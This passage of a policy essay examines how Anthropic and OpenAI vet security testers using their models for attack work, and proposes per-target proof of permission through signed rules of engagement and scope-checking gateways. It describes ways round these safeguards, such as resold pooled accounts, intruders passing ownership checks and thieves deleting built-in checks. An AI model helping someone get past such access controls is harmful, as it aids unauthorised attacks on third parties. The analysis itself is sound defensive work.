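Independent researchers lose the most from these rules. Anthropic lets them apply only for Defense Access, which covers checking vulnerabilities but not developing exploits. A skilled tester who opens a one-person firm can't meet the requirement for two certified testers, but could qualify with a CVE credit instead. For those who can't qualify, verification doesn't reduce false positives on attack work.

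Location can exclude people before their requests are screened. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* notes that users in China can't directly use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. It also describes sellers who open fraudulent accounts in bulk, pool the free credits and route their customers' prompts through those accounts. An honest researcher in China who buys such access will share accounts with other customers, possibly including criminals, so an account's history is nearly useless as evidence about any one customer. As with the American export rules, a person's country is easy to check but is weak evidence of their intent.

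Verification also reduces users' privacy. A penetration tester's conversations may contain a client's passwords and a list of unfixed flaws, and some clients will not want an AI company to store them. OpenAI doesn't include an exemption from data storage with Daybreak. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data on cloud systems they control, but for now most participants have to let Anthropic store it. However, without some record of what users do, a company would find it much harder to notice that an unauthorised person was using a verified account.

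### Could the target's owner confirm permission?

Even a perfect identity check would not show whether a user has permission to test a particular target. A testing firm hired by one hospital has no right to attack another, but its approval from Anthropic or OpenAI would be the same in both cases. Both companies' rules on permission rely largely on the user's word. OpenAI limits Daybreak to systems that users own or have explicit permission to test, and Anthropic requires red teams to confirm that their tests are authorised.

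An AI company could instead require proof of permission for each target. Certificate authorities, which vouch for the identity of websites, already ask applicants to show that they control a site by placing a code on it or in its domain records. For a penetration test, the client could digitally sign rules of engagement that name the tester, the permitted addresses and the dates. The AI agent would connect to the target through a gateway that checked the signature and blocked traffic to any other address.

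This would help most with targets that agents would otherwise refuse to attack for anyone. For example, Jones and colleagues' rule for hospitals could exempt tests the hospital had signed. A dishonest tester could still misuse data from that hospital, but could not use the same approval to attack a different one.

Anthropic already requires customers who reach Claude through a cloud provider to link their account by running a command that only the account's administrator can run. This proves that they control the account from which they use Claude, but not that they control any system they want to test. Anthropic could extend this check to restrict an agent's attacks to machines in the linked account.

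But an intruder can control a company's systems without having any authority over them. ShinyHunters-linked attackers once went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud environment in about three hours. They could then have passed verification by placing a code on the victim's websites or linking its account. It would be safer to contact someone at the client company using independently obtained details, but this would be slower and could fail if the intruder also controlled that person's email.

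Bug bounty programmes are an easier place to start because the owner has already published the permission. A gateway could check the target against the programme's list of allowed hosts without knowing who the tester was, which would help independent researchers. Talos found one researcher who had given the model a list of allowed and excluded hosts from a private bug bounty programme on Bugcrowd. The programme's other rules, such as a ban on testing while logged in, would be harder to enforce automatically.

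The closest existing arrangement is OpenAI's partner programme. According to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), security companies such as NCC Group and SpecterOps agree the limits of each job with their clients and keep control of the model. The safeguards can include a defined testing scope, logging and human oversight. OpenAI also lets Daybreak customers restrict its coding agent, Codex, to chosen systems. These restrictions can keep an agent within the chosen systems, but they can't stop a dishonest user from choosing systems they aren't authorised to test.

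Neither company's published programme rules include a check with the target's owner before each test, so proof of permission for individual targets remains largely a proposal. Such proof would also work better for live attacks than for requests to write tools. A company could confirm that the tester had permission to run the password script on one laptop, but the finished script would work on any other laptop. If the company built a permission check into the script, a thief could delete that check.
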